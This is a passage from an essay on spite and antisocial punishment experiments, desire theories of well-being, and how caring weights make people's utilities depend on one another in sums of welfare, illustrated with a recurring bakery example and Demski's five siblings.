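In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same game in 16 cities. Each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got only 0.4 back. After seeing what the others had contributed, members could pay one token to take three from another member.

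People in all the cities punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This was rare in Boston and Copenhagen but common in Athens and Muscat, and in some places it was severe enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. It was more common in countries where the rule of law and norms against things like tax evasion were weaker.

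The city made a large difference, but the game provides little evidence of why people punished. A free-rider who lost tokens in one round may suspect that the generous members punished him and take revenge in the next. He may also resent people whose generosity makes him look bad, or want to be ahead of them. Karakostas and colleagues' meta-analysis excludes games like this one, where people can punish but the victims can't respond directly, because good and bad motives are too hard to tell apart in them.

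### Designs that separate the motives

To separate the motives, an experimenter can remove the reason for one of them and see how much destruction is left.

| Motive | What removes the reason for it |
|---|---|
| Envy | Both people start with the same income |
| Retaliation | Only one of them can do any harm |
| Punishment thought deserved | The victim has done nothing, or the participant learns of a good excuse |
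| Pleasure in harm | Nothing; it is what remains when the other reasons are gone |

Removing the threat of harm reduces destruction the most. In first-strike games, a player can pay to disable the other, who then can't strike back. Jeon and Mago describe one by Abbink and de Haan in which the destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could strike and zero when only one could. In another, by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the participants struck when both could and 4% when only they could. Fear explains most of these strikes. Striking first protects the striker, so it isn't evidence that they want the other person to be worse off.

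Destruction is more common in one-sided versions of the joy-of-destruction game. Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of participants destroyed a stranger's money when the stranger could do nothing to them. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found about 11% in an experiment with more than 400 Americans. Destruction was free in that experiment, which may be why the figure is well above the 4% and zero in the first-strike games.

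Researchers can test whether the wish to harm someone depends on believing they deserve it by changing what people know about the victim. During the pandemic, the Japanese government asked certain businesses to close, and some stayed open. Takahashi and Tanaka found that participants would pay to reduce donations to those businesses. When participants learned that a business was taking safety precautions or was close to bankruptcy, they reduced donations no more than in the ordinary case. People who simply enjoyed harming businesses would have had no reason to hold back, so the participants seem to have been punishing businesses they thought deserved it.

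The best estimate of pleasure in harm comes from *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 4,243 Slovak adults received €2 each and could pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of another participant's money. Of these, 13% said they would do so even if the other person destroyed none of theirs. Bauer and colleagues worried that letting people only harm or do nothing makes them think of conflict, or suggests that the researchers want to see some harm. So they ran a new version with 3,349 adults, in which the other person made no decisions and participants could also pay 20 cents to give that person €1. Only 3.3% chose to destroy, while 14.7% chose to give.

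The experiments differed in method as well as in the option to help. In the earlier one, participants had to say in advance what they would do in each possible case, which raises measured destruction, according to Karakostas and colleagues. Still, the drop from 13% to 3.3% suggests that much of the destruction in standard experiments has little to do with a settled wish to hurt people. Boredom may contribute too. Jeon and Mago report an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which participants destroyed much less when they had something else to do.

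The 3.3% figure varies with how the decision is made. When Bauer and colleagues told participants that they were one of three anonymous deciders and that chance would pick whose decision counted, the figure rose to 5.2%. Slovak students showed a larger rise, from 4% to 13%, in a game where they could only harm. When three students had to discuss the choice and agree on it, only 2% of groups destroyed anything. Of the few groups in which most members had privately favoured destruction, 89% decided against it. More people may therefore be willing to hurt a stranger than will do it under their own name or argue for it aloud. Whether such a wish would survive longer reflection is a separate question.

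A participant who destroys a passive stranger's money might still want only to be richer than the stranger. If their incomes are equal, she has no need to catch up, but she could still take pride in being ahead. An experiment could rule this out by giving her far more money than the stranger and seeing if she still pays to destroy the stranger's share, or by letting her choose between gaining a euro and destroying one of the stranger's. Someone who wants only to be ahead should like both options about equally, and would take the euro if she also cares at all about having money.

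### Political opponents, hell and spiteful traits

Losing a euro is a very small harm. The man from the lawsuit might pay a little to spoil Lena's opening day and still be horrified if she lost her home. Researchers can't let people ruin each other's lives, so evidence about larger harms comes from how people treat groups they dislike and from what they say they want. At least for small sums, what people say they would do is a fair guide to what they do. Jeon and Mago cite a comparison by Masclet and Rebière in which people destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but the pattern was the same.

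People treat opponents worse than allies. LSE's *Do Russians want to punish fellow citizens who oppose the war* (2022) describes an online experiment in which supporters of the war in Ukraine could give money to another Russian or take some away. On average, they gave 2.14 cents to recipients who supported the war and took 12.76 cents from those who opposed it. Greed can't explain the difference, since a cent taken from either group was worth the same. Those who fully supported the war gave its supporters about 5 cents on average and took about 15 cents from its opponents. These averages don't show how many people were hostile, because a few people taking a lot could produce the same average as many people taking a little.

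In Chowdhury and colleagues' American experiment, destruction rose among supporters of both main parties once they knew the other person's politics, and it rose more among Democrats. Republicans responded more to differences in income. Mill and Morgan, also cited by Jeon and Mago, found that Trump voters were more spiteful overall but treated both sides alike, while Clinton voters were harsher towards Trump supporters. This hostility is hard to classify. A partisan may hate the other side for its own sake, or she may think its supporters have done real damage and should be punished for it. In the second case, she would stop wanting to hurt them if she changed her mind about the damage.

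People's willingness to harm others also depends on what their peers do. In a 2018 experiment by Bauer and colleagues, Slovak adolescents were more than twice as likely to copy their peers' destructive choices when the victim belonged to the Roma minority as when the victim shared their own ethnicity. They hardly discriminated when their peers were peaceful. So a survey of isolated individuals could miss hostility that appears once other people start acting on it.

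Hell is the most extreme harm that large numbers of people take seriously. In Pew Research Center polls, more than half of American adults say they believe in it. Believing in hell doesn't imply wanting anyone to be there, and many believers would be relieved to learn that it is empty. The man from the lawsuit may believe that unrepentant liars go to hell and that Lena lied in court, and still hope that she repents. An atheist may wish that hell existed so that a few dictators would suffer there.

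Approval is closer to a wish, but people can approve of a punishment without wanting anyone to suffer. A believer who calls hell just may only be deferring to God's judgement, and someone who favours harsh prison sentences may want to deter crime or keep dangerous people locked up. To find out who wants the suffering itself, a survey would have to remove these other reasons. It could ask whether respondents would end a wrongdoer's torment if he could never hurt anyone again and nobody else would hear of their decision. It should also specify the wrongdoer and the length of the torment, because wanting a murderer to suffer for a year is very different from wanting an ordinary political opponent to suffer for ever.

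Psychologists also measure spite as a personality trait. In *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (2014), David Marcus and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with statements, including that they would take one punch if someone they disliked got two. High scorers also tended to score high on aggression and psychopathy. Such scales are good for ranking people, but the share of people they count as spiteful depends on the cutoff chosen. The statement about punches concerns someone the respondent already dislikes, so it may measure grudges.

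Erin Buckels and colleagues came closer to isolating pleasure in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). Participants could blast loud noise at an opponent who never did the same to them, but some had to complete a tedious task first. People who scored high on a measure of sadism were willing to do the task, unlike people with other unpleasant traits, such as narcissism. The experiment was small, but it suggests that some people seek out chances to hurt someone who has done nothing to them.

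### How many people have each motive?

Some of the four motives are so much more common than others that a single figure for hostility would be misleading. The ranges below are rough and cover only small harms in experiments.

| Motive | Share of people who act on it | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | 10% to 50% | The behindness-averse students of Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk at the low end; burning of unfair gifts at the high end |
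| Retaliation | 9% to 15% on mere suspicion, and probably many more after a real attack | Destroyers in Abbink and Herrmann's games who expected the same treatment |
| Punishment thought deserved | A majority, if the fine is small and the offence clear | Games where people can fine free-riders |
| Pleasure in harm | 0% to 5% | Bauer and colleagues' version with an option to help |

The high figure for envy certainly includes some people who acted from a sense of justice. The clearest evidence on deserved punishment is Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), in which 84% of participants paid to punish somebody at least once in six rounds. The range for pleasure in harm leaves out the 11% and 15.5% from the one-sided games, because participants in those games could only harm or do nothing. If an option to help makes people hide their hostility, the upper end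 should be nearer 15%.

We cannot use these figures to estimate how many people want others to suffer extreme harm. Perhaps very few of the people who would pay 20 cents to make a stranger lose a euro would want that stranger tortured. That share might be 1% or 0.01%, and the difference could matter a great deal if even a small group can extract concessions by bargaining.

Surveys are bad at measuring such small shares. In 2013, the firm Public Policy Polling asked American voters whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, and 4% said yes. Some of them may have meant it, but many were surely joking or not paying attention. Suppose a share p of the population sincerely wants some extreme harm, a share c answers carelessly, and a careless person picks the hostile answer with probability r. The survey will then show

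(1 − c)p + cr.

If 4% of respondents answer carelessly and half of them pick the hostile answer, the survey will record 2% hostile answers when nobody is hostile and 2.96% when 1% are. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way, so a single survey can barely distinguish the two cases. A larger sample shrinks the margin but doesn't reduce the share of careless answers. To tell the cases apart, researchers would also need to know that share to within a fraction of a percentage point.

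Bauer and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. About a fifth of their participants failed at least one attention check, and excluding them lowers the share who destroyed money from 3.3% to 2.8%. Someone who clicks at random among three options will choose destruction a third of the time, so if about 8% of the remaining participants were clicking at random, they would account for the entire 2.8%. Using real money discourages joke answers to some extent, but a joke answer cost only 20 cents.

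Surveys could also undercount people who want others to be worse off, and this error is just as hard to rule out. People who enjoy hurting others know that most people disapprove, and they may lie about it or never join a survey panel. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help identify careless answers, since someone who clicks at random among three options has only a one in nine chance of picking the hostile one both times. It wouldn't identify people who repeat a joke answer or who hide their hostility both times.

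## Is what I want for you part of my own good?

Experiments can show what people want for others, but not whether they are better off when they get it. If Lena's neighbour wants her bakery to do well and it does, he gets what he wanted. But a sum that measures how well everyone's life is going should include his wish only if getting it makes his own life go better.

### Desire theories of well-being

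On the desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants and worse when she doesn't. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) that nearly all the theory's defenders also think stronger desires count for more. You get what you want, in this sense, when the thing you want happens, whatever you feel. If you want your team to win and it does, you have got what you wanted even if you slept through the match.

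The theory has two main rivals. Hedonists think that only the quality of someone's experiences matters. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. Lena's mother reasons like an objective list theorist when she says that a steady income is good for Lena whatever Lena thinks.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls the simplest desire theory unrestricted because it counts a person's desires whatever they are about. He rejects it because of a case often known as the stranger on the train. Parfit meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feels sympathy, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. On the unrestricted theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds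 implausible.

A defender could accept this result, but it is harder to accept when the preference covers more strangers. Someone who strongly wanted every sick person in the world to recover would benefit from thousands of cures a day that she never heard about. On this theory, she could have a splendid life while lying ill and lonely in bed. The man who lost his lawsuit to Lena would also benefit if her bakery closed ten years after he had moved abroad and lost track of her.

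The case leaves open the possibility that some desires about other people matter to one's own life. Parfit barely knew the stranger, did nothing to bring about the recovery and never learned of it. A parent's wish for their child to do well usually differs in all three respects, and philosophers disagree about which of them matter.

### Overvold's argument from self-sacrifice

Mark Overvold found a different fault in the theory. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argues that it makes self-sacrifice impossible. In his main example, which Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, examines at length, a father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He owns nothing of value except a large life insurance policy. After thinking it over carefully, he arranges his own death to look like an accident. The insurance pays,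 and his sons get their education and live happily. Surely the father sacrificed himself, but the theory implies that he didn't:

1. A sacrifice is an act that someone does voluntarily, knowing what will follow, and that leaves her worse off than something else she could have done.
2. Someone who acts voluntarily does what she most wants to do, all things considered.
3. All of her desires bear on what is good for her, including her desires about other people.
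4. When her desires conflict, her informed preference at the time settles which option is best for her.

Together, the last three claims imply that whatever an informed person does voluntarily is the best thing she could have done for herself. So no one who knowingly and voluntarily gives something up, whether a soldier, a parent or a donor, can be making a sacrifice. Since people obviously do make sacrifices, at least one of the claims must be false.

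People sometimes act from duty, so one might doubt that they always do what they most want. Overvold replies that he uses "want" broadly, for anything that moves a person to act, so someone who does her duty wanted to do it. This defends the second claim but makes the third harder to believe. Getting what you long for is plausibly good for you, but it is much less plausible that you benefit whenever an act achieves what moved you to do it.

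Overvold rejects the third claim. He thinks only some desires bear on a person's own good, and that the father's wish for his sons is not one of them. According to Heathwood, several philosophers accepted the criticism, including Richard Brandt, who had once defended a desire theory.

Heathwood keeps all the father's desires and rejects the fourth claim. He thinks we should judge each life the father could lead by adding up the desires that would be satisfied in it and subtracting those that would be frustrated, each weighted by its strength, rather than by asking which life he prefers at the moment of choice. If the father lives, he will regret for some time that he couldn't pay for college, but he will get over it and, over several decades, get many other things he wants. His longer life can therefore contain far more satisfaction than the one he chose, in which case his choice was a sacrifice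 even though he preferred it.

Heathwood offers a case in which someone who vividly understood all this might still prefer the life with less satisfaction. A good Samaritan can choose between two futures. In one, she lives in luxury and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable and she no longer minds. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer cares that they do. She picks the toil because of what she wants now, although she knows the luxury would satisfy her later desires much better.

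This reply works best when the loss from the sacrifice comes later. Heathwood also considers Alice, who would love to go dancing on Friday but volunteers at a soup kitchen and stays all evening because she thinks it right. Since she stays, perhaps she wants to be at the kitchen more, gets more satisfaction there and so gives up nothing. Heathwood answers that whether she gives anything up depends on the desires she would have had at the disco, and dancing might have made her forget the kitchen. If she would instead have spent the whole night wishing she were helping, he doubts that going to the kitchen made her worse off. This is reasonable in Alice's case, but it oddly implies that people sacrifice less for others the more steadfastly they care about them.

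Parfit's drug case is also a problem for adding up desires. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that gives you, every morning from now on, an extremely strong desire for another dose. The doses are free, plentiful, and neither pleasant nor painful. Each morning you satisfy a strong desire, so a theory that adds up desires implies that the addiction improves your life, which few people would believe. Parfit prefers to count only a person's preferences about her life as a whole, or about large parts of it, and you would prefer not to be addicted. But if we count whole-life preferences without leaving out desires about others, the father who prefers to die for his sons is again a counterexample. So a desire theorist who agrees with Parfit about the drug has a strong reason to agree with Overvold that some desires don't count.

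Heathwood argues against relying on whole-life preferences because people change their minds about which life they would rather lead, so the same life could be both good and bad overall, depending on when we ask. He also says that his simple theory may need refining. Even if a refined version dealt with the drug case, his reply to Overvold would not address the stranger's recovery, which still benefits Parfit as long as every desire counts.

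### Sympathy and commitment

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen divided concern for others into sympathy and commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in a 2012 blog post on the essay, *Amartya Sen’s commitments*).

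Suppose Lena's oven breaks in her first month, and her neighbour and her brother Tom each give her $1,000 towards a new one. Each could have spent the money on a holiday worth 3 units of personal utility to him. The neighbour has been lying awake over Lena's troubles, and giving spares him distress worth 5 units, so he ends up 2 better off. Tom isn't distressed. He gives because he thinks a brother should and gets no comfort from it, so he ends up 3 worse off.

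An economist who saw only the two gifts would have no reason to treat the men differently, and could describe both with a positive caring weight for Lena. If she then treated the resulting utility function as a measure of welfare, she would report that Tom had gained, although he had lost a holiday. Sen objected to using one ranking for all these purposes. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he writes that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if she has no use for the distinctions between her choices, her interests, her welfare and her idea of what should be done, and he doubts that a single preference ordering can represent all four.

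To tell the two motives apart, Sen asked whether the person would have made the same choice if it hadn't been the best one for her own welfare. If the neighbour acts only from sympathy, he would take a pill that let him sleep soundly without helping Lena, and keep his $1,000. The dictators who turned down free information about how their choice would affect the recipient may have been looking for a similar way to avoid discomfort without helping.

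People can also have both motives at once. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that someone can feel sympathy but act for another reason. The neighbour may be losing sleep and yet be willing to help even if he had the pill. Sen's broader definition counts his gift as commitment, even though giving leaves him better off. Peacock concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the person's reason for acting, whatever the act does to her welfare.

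So the neighbour's sleepless nights belong to his personal utility, v, whatever he does about them, because they are part of his own life. Tom's concern for Lena appears only in his total utility, U, and only if "want" has Overvold's broad sense, since Sen thought that committed people act on reasons that may run against their preferences. A defender of the unrestricted theory would add that Tom did get something from his gift, because he wanted Lena to have a working oven and now she has one. But it is hard to say what he got if he feels no different and his own life is the same except for the holiday he missed.

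### Which desires to leave out

A theorist can avoid these problems by counting only a person's desires about herself. Overvold proposes that a desire counts if what the person wants logically could not be the case at a given time unless she existed then. Lena can't run a bakery without existing, so her wish to run one counts. The bakery could thrive without the neighbour, so his wish doesn't. The father's sons can go to college after he is dead, so his wish for them to go doesn't count, and his death is a sacrifice after all. If the neighbour enjoys hearing about the bakery, his enjoyment still counts, since he has to exist to enjoy anything.

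Parfit discusses a loophole in a similar view, which he calls the Success Theory. A parent in exile, cut off from his children, might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, which sounds like a desire about himself. Parfit replies that it isn't really one. If an avalanche kills one of the children and the parent never hears of it, a new statement becomes true of the parent, but only in the way that one becomes true of Confucius whenever someone on his planet cuts a cheek while shaving. His reply seems right, but it means we can't tell from the wording alone which desires are about a person's own life, and Overvold's logical test may not close the loophole either.

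The hardest case for this restriction is a parent who is not in exile. Suppose Lena's mother comes to approve of the bakery, wants it to succeed more than she wants anything for herself, and sees it succeed. If only desires about herself count, she benefits only from her own pleasure. Heathwood finds it counterintuitive to ignore people's desires for the success of their children, or even of their team. If what you want most tonight is for your team to win, and it wins, he thinks something has gone well for you.

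Another option is to count only desires whose satisfaction the person experiences. The stranger's recovery then doesn't count, because Parfit never hears of it, while the mother benefits from the success she sees. This restriction is harder to defend when the person is deceived. Suppose the bakery failed in its first year, and Lena, to spare her mother, sends her cheerful photographs of someone else's shop. Her mother never finds out. A theorist who cares only about what her mother's experiences are like must say that her life goes exactly as well as if the bakery had thrived. One who also requires that the desire come true can say that she misses a benefit, but not that she is harmed. Parfit thinks that being deceived is bad for someone who strongly wants not to be, even if she never notices. We may pity the mother only because we imagine her finding out, but she wanted the bakery to thrive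 and probably wouldn't have accepted the mere appearance of success.

A theorist could also count only desires that are part of a person's projects, the things she has worked to bring about. Parfit comes close to this in another case of an exiled parent, who worked hard to give his children a good start. One child becomes unemployable because of the education the parent chose, another has a mental breakdown and another becomes a petty thief. Parfit judges that if these failures partly result from the parent's mistakes, they are bad for him even though he never learns of them, because he strongly wanted to be a successful parent. He thinks they would be just as bad for him if they happened after his death, since death only makes it certain that he will never know.

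However, a parent's project can fail through no fault of his own. If a father has spent twenty years bringing up a daughter who then dies in an avalanche, it seems strange that her death should be less bad for him than a career his mistakes had spoiled. Overvold's father is a harder case, because sending his sons to college was clearly his project and he cared about it more than anything else. If desires that belong to projects count, and his overall preference decides between them, his death was again the best thing for him.

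The table shows what each view implies about changes in a person's good, leaving aside any pleasure or distress she feels.

| Case | All desires | Only those about oneself | Only those whose satisfaction one experiences | Only one's projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger recovers, and Parfit never hears of it | Benefit | No change | No change | No change |
| A mother sees her daughter succeed, but had no part in it | Benefit | No change | Benefit | No change |
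| Friends deceive someone, and she never notices | Harm | Harm | No change | Harm only if a project depends on their honesty |
| A parent's mistakes ruin his children's lives, and he never hears of it | Harm | Harm, if he wanted to be a good parent | No change | Harm |

None of the restrictions gives the answer most people would expect in every case, but they disagree mainly about people who are close to each other or at least learn how the other is doing. All of them imply that a person gains nothing from the good fortune of a stranger she never hears about and has done nothing to help. In a sum over a large population, most pairs of people are strangers of this kind.

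### Measuring welfare or giving people a say

Whether to leave such wishes out of the sum depends on what the sum is for. Suppose ten friends jointly own some money and can either share it out or pay for a stranger's operation. Paying would lower each friend's personal utility by 1 and raise the patient's by 8. The friends would take no comfort from helping, but they are committed to it and give the patient's personal utility a caring weight of 0.2. Each friend's total utility would change by −1 + 0.2 × 8 = 0.6, so all ten friends and the patient want the money spent on the operation.

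Yet paying lowers the sum of personal utilities by 10 − 8 = 2, because the friends together sacrifice more than the patient gains. If they also felt sympathy, and helping gave each of them comfort worth 0.3 units, they would lose only 7 between them and the sum would rise by 1. A sum meant to measure welfare has to reflect that difference, so it should use personal utility. Adding up total utilities would give the wrong figure for how much better off the operation made people.

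If the purpose is to decide what to do with the money, it would be odd to overrule all eleven people because the friends would be better off keeping it. In an election, a voter who supports a tax that she will pay and others will benefit from has the same vote as everybody else, and nobody asks whether the tax is good for her. A sum meant to give each person a say may therefore use total utility, although this leaves open whether the patient's gain is then counted too many times.

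Parfit can consistently deny that the stranger's recovery is good for him and still expect his wish to count if someone asks him whether to fund a cure. Similarly, even if Lena's career is no part of her mother's good, her mother might still be entitled to a say in it. To exclude her, we would have to argue that the decision is Lena's to make.

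## What happens when people's utilities depend on one another?

When the ten friends pay for a stranger's operation, the patient gains 8 units of personal utility. A sum of total utilities counts that gain once for the patient and again for each friend at a caring weight of 0.2, so the gain adds 24 units to the sum rather than 8. The calculation is this easy only because the friends care about the patient's personal utility and the patient doesn't care about them. If people care about each other's total utilities, a gain to one person also raises the total utility of everyone who cares about her, which in turn raises the total utility of everyone who cares about them, including her.

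The economist Francis Edgeworth used caring weights in 1881 to study how two people might settle a contract. If the first person's own utility is P and the second's is Π, he suggested, the first might in a calm moment try to maximise P + λΠ, and the second Π + μP. He called λ and μ coefficients of effective sympathy. As they grow, the two people disagree over a narrower range of deals, and when both coefficients reach 1, they want the same deal, the one that maximises P + Π. Edgeworth thought that people already bargained like this at home and might one day do so in politics.

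Edgeworth's P and Π contain no sympathy, so in his version each person cares about the other's personal utility. But someone who wants Lena to get what she wants may also want her to get what she wants for her brother. To include this, we let each person care about the other's total utility:

U₁ = v₁ + aU₂ and U₂ = v₂ + bU₁,

where a and b are the caring weights.

### Two people

Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = v₁ + av₂ + abU₁, and therefore

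U₁ = (v₁ + av₂)/(1 − ab).

In the same way, U₂ = (v₂ + bv₁)/(1 − ab).

Suppose Lena gives her brother Tom a caring weight of 0.4, and he gives her 0.5. Her bakery raises her personal utility by 8. That raises Tom's total utility by 4, which raises Lena's by another 1.6, which raises Tom's by another 0.8, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the gain by ab, here 0.2, so the later gains soon become too small to matter. Lena's gains add up to 10 and Tom's to 5, the same totals the formulas give.

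As long as 1 − ab is positive, dividing by it doesn't change anyone's ranking of outcomes. Tom therefore makes the same choices he would make if, as in Edgeworth's version, he cared about Lena's personal utility rather than her overall utility, and nobody could tell from his choices which one he cares about. This is true only for two people, because with a third, Tom's choices start to depend on whom Lena cares about.

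The sum of total utilities does change. In Lena and Tom's case, her personal utility counts 1.875 times in the sum and his counts 1.75 times. Hers counts for more because he cares about her more than she cares about him.

### When the echoes don't die out

The AI researcher Abram Demski imagines two lovers, Avery and Briar, who have no personal preferences and care only about each other. Each gives the other's total utility a weight of 1, so the equations require only that their utilities be equal. Both could be 5 or both could be −1,000, and nothing in their preferences favours one answer over another.

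If Avery has even one personal preference, the equations have no solution. Say Avery gets 1 unit of personal utility from a good breakfast. Avery's total utility must then be 1 higher than Briar's, but Briar's must equal Avery's. The formula would require dividing by zero, because a and b are both 1.

Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, describe a similar couple whose utilities have a nonlinear relationship. Each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so both can be 0 or both can be 1. Ray and Vohra interpret this as two people in love who could be happy together or unhappy together. That may be realistic, but adding up the couple's utilities requires knowing which of the two outcomes has occurred.

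If both weights are 2, the formula gives U₁ = −(v₁ + 2v₂)/3, so both people's total utilities fall when either one's personal utility rises. For example, if each has a personal utility of 3, each has a total utility of −3, which satisfies the equations because 3 + 2 × (−3) = −3. This has the strange implication that two people who care deeply about each other would both be better off with a worse dinner.

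Ray and Vohra quote the economist David Pearce's explanation that if the first person's personal utility falls by 1, the second person's total utility should fall by 2, which should lower the first person's by a further 4, and so on forever. People reacting to each other would never arrive at the formula's solution, which Ray and Vohra call absurd.

Edgeworth's version always has a solution, because nobody's utility depends on anyone's total utility. But people who care this much can still disagree. Bergstrom (1971), in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*, describes a case in which each person insists that the other should get the better share. Suppose two people are dividing a cake. The first wants to hand over a little more if a times the other's gain exceeds her own loss, and the second wants to hand it back if b times the first person's gain exceeds his own loss.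 Both can be true of the same slice only if ab is greater than 1, so the condition that makes echoes die out, ab less than 1, also rules out this disagreement.

### Larger groups

For more than two people, we can put the caring weights in a table, A, with one row for each person showing how much she cares about each of the others. The equations then become

U = v + AU,

where U and v are lists with one entry per person. The solution is

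U = (I − A)⁻¹v = v + Av + A²v + A³v + …

Here, I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term Av is what each person gets from other people's personal utilities. The term A²v is what each person gets from those people's concern for the people they care about, and each later term adds one more link to this chain of concern.

If no weight is negative, the result depends on whether the series converges. If it does, everybody has exactly one total utility, and nobody's total falls when someone's personal utility rises. If it doesn't, the equations have no solution, more than one, or an absurd one like the couple's. The series always converges if each person's weights for the others add up to less than 1, because every echo is then smaller than the one before.

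This is stricter than necessary. Suppose Lena's aunt gives Lena's utility a weight of 3, and Lena gives her aunt's a weight of 0.2. The aunt's weight is above 1, but each round trip multiplies a gain by 0.6, so the repeated effects shrink toward zero. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, shows that we can study well-behaved systems with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. A system of benevolent people has a dominant diagonal if we can choose units for their utilities so that each person's weights add up to less than 1. If we measure the aunt's utility in units four times as large, her weight for Lena becomes 0.75 and Lena's weight for her becomes 0.8. The change of units doesn't affect the product of the weights or what the two women want.

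Bergstrom also extends the theory to infinitely many people, so it can model families over endless generations. If each generation gives its children's total utility a weight of 0.5, it indirectly gives its grandchildren's personal utility a weight of 0.25 and its great-grandchildren's 0.125, even though nobody cares about great-grandchildren directly. If each generation cared only about its children's personal utility, the grandchildren would get no weight.

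The condition is hard to meet in a large group. If each of n people gives every other person the same weight w, each echo is (n − 1)w times the last, so w has to be below 1/(n − 1). Suppose the ten friends and the patient all gave one another's total utilities a weight of 0.2. Each echo would be twice the last, and the formula implies that everyone's total utility would fall by 1 if everyone's personal utility rose by 1. Among eight billion people, w would have to be smaller than about one in eight billion.

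The altruistic students in Bruhin and colleagues' experiments had much larger weights than that, but they were deciding only about money, and about one stranger at a time. The results therefore don't show that anyone gives such weights to everybody's total utility. People may well care less about each person as the group grows. Someone who cares about the average utility of everyone else, for instance, gives each person a smaller weight in a larger group. But a theorist can't give everyone in the world a fixed, positive weight for every stranger's total utility. Weights for personal utility don't have this problem, because personal utilities don't feed back into one another.

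### Five siblings

A second example from Demski shows how caring weights affect a sum. Primus, Secundus, Tertius, Quartus and Quintus are siblings who care about one another's total utilities. Primus gives each of the others a caring weight of 0.2, while the other four give each of their siblings a weight of 0.1.

Write V for the sum of the other four's personal utilities and S for the sum of their total utilities. Primus's total utility is then

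U_P = v_P + 0.2S.

Each of the other four has his own personal utility, plus 0.1 times Primus's total utility, plus 0.1 times the total utility of each of his three remaining siblings. If we add up these four equations, we get S = V + 0.4U_P + 0.3S, or 0.7S = V + 0.4U_P. Solving this together with the equation for Primus gives

U_P = (35v_P + 10V)/31 and S = (20v_P + 50V)/31.

The sum of all five total utilities is therefore (55v_P + 60V)/31. Primus's personal utility gets a weight of 55/31, about 1.77, and each of the others' gets 60/31, about 1.94. Suppose their parents have one concert ticket, and Primus would enjoy the concert 5% more than Secundus. The sum is still higher if Secundus gets the ticket, because Primus would have to enjoy the concert over 9% more to make up for his smaller weight.

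Part of the difference comes from Primus's own total utility, which includes more of his siblings' good than theirs include of his. The rest comes from his siblings' total utilities, which include less of his good than of one another's. Secundus gives Primus and Tertius the same caring weight, but once we include the echoes, his total utility contains 0.161 times Primus's personal utility and 0.176 times Tertius's. This is because a gain to Tertius also pleases Primus, who cares about his siblings more than the others do. Counting only as far as the second echo, if Tertius gains 1 unit, Secundus gets 0.1 directly, 0.02 because Primus is pleased, and 0.01 each because Quartus and Quintus are pleased. If Primus gains 1 unit, Secundus gets 0.1 directly and 0.01 through each of the other three.

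Demski objects that Primus loses out because he cares more, and proposes letting people care only about each other's personal utilities, as Edgeworth did. Secundus then gives Primus and Tertius the same weight, 0.1. But the sum still favours the others. Primus's personal utility counts once in his own total utility and 0.1 times in each of his four siblings', which makes 1.4. Secundus's counts once in his own, 0.2 times in Primus's and 0.1 times in each of the other three, which makes 1.5.

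The table shows what happens if we change how much Primus cares and leave the others' weights at 0.1. Each cell gives the weight of Primus's personal utility in the sum, followed by the weight of each sibling's.

| Primus's weight for each sibling | If everyone cares about total utility | If everyone cares about personal utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 and 1.43 | 1.4 and 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 and 1.67 | 1.4 and 1.4 |
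| 0.2 | 1.77 and 1.94 | 1.4 and 1.5 |

When Primus becomes more altruistic, his weight rises in the middle column and stays at 1.4 in the right-hand one, where it depends only on how much the others care about him. But his siblings' weights rise faster in both columns, and whether he gets the ticket depends on how his weight compares with theirs. By this measure, he would do best if he were entirely selfish, with about 10% more weight than each of his siblings in the middle column and about 8% more in the right-hand one. Demski's proposal therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it. This comparison doesn't settle whether the gap is unfair to Primus.

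There are also positions in between. Paul Samuelson, whom Ray and Vohra discuss, distinguished a person's first-order utility, which depends only on their own consumption, from their second-order utility, which depends on everybody's first-order utilities. Third-order utility depends on other people's second-order utilities, and so on. With the original caring weights, adding up the siblings' second-order utilities gives Primus's first-order utility a weight of 1.4 and each of the others' a weight of 1.5. Adding up third-order utilities gives 1.6 and 1.73, and the next step gives 1.69 and 1.84. The weights approach 1.77 and 1.94, so caring about total utility is equivalent to continuing this sequence without end.

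Caring only about people's personal utility also has an odd consequence, because it can leave out what they want most. Suppose Lena wants Tom to recover from an illness more than she wants anything for herself. A neighbour who cares only about Lena's personal utility would ignore that wish, apart from the worry it causes her. Someone who wants Lena to get what she wants would surely include it. Demski accepts this point but doesn't know how to balance it against the incentive to care less. The doll collector's friend in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* probably has a version of total utility in mind, since she wants people to get whatever they want. But a person who cares about Lena's total utility also takes on any grudges she has, which many of her friends would refuse to do.

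### When everyone does what she likes

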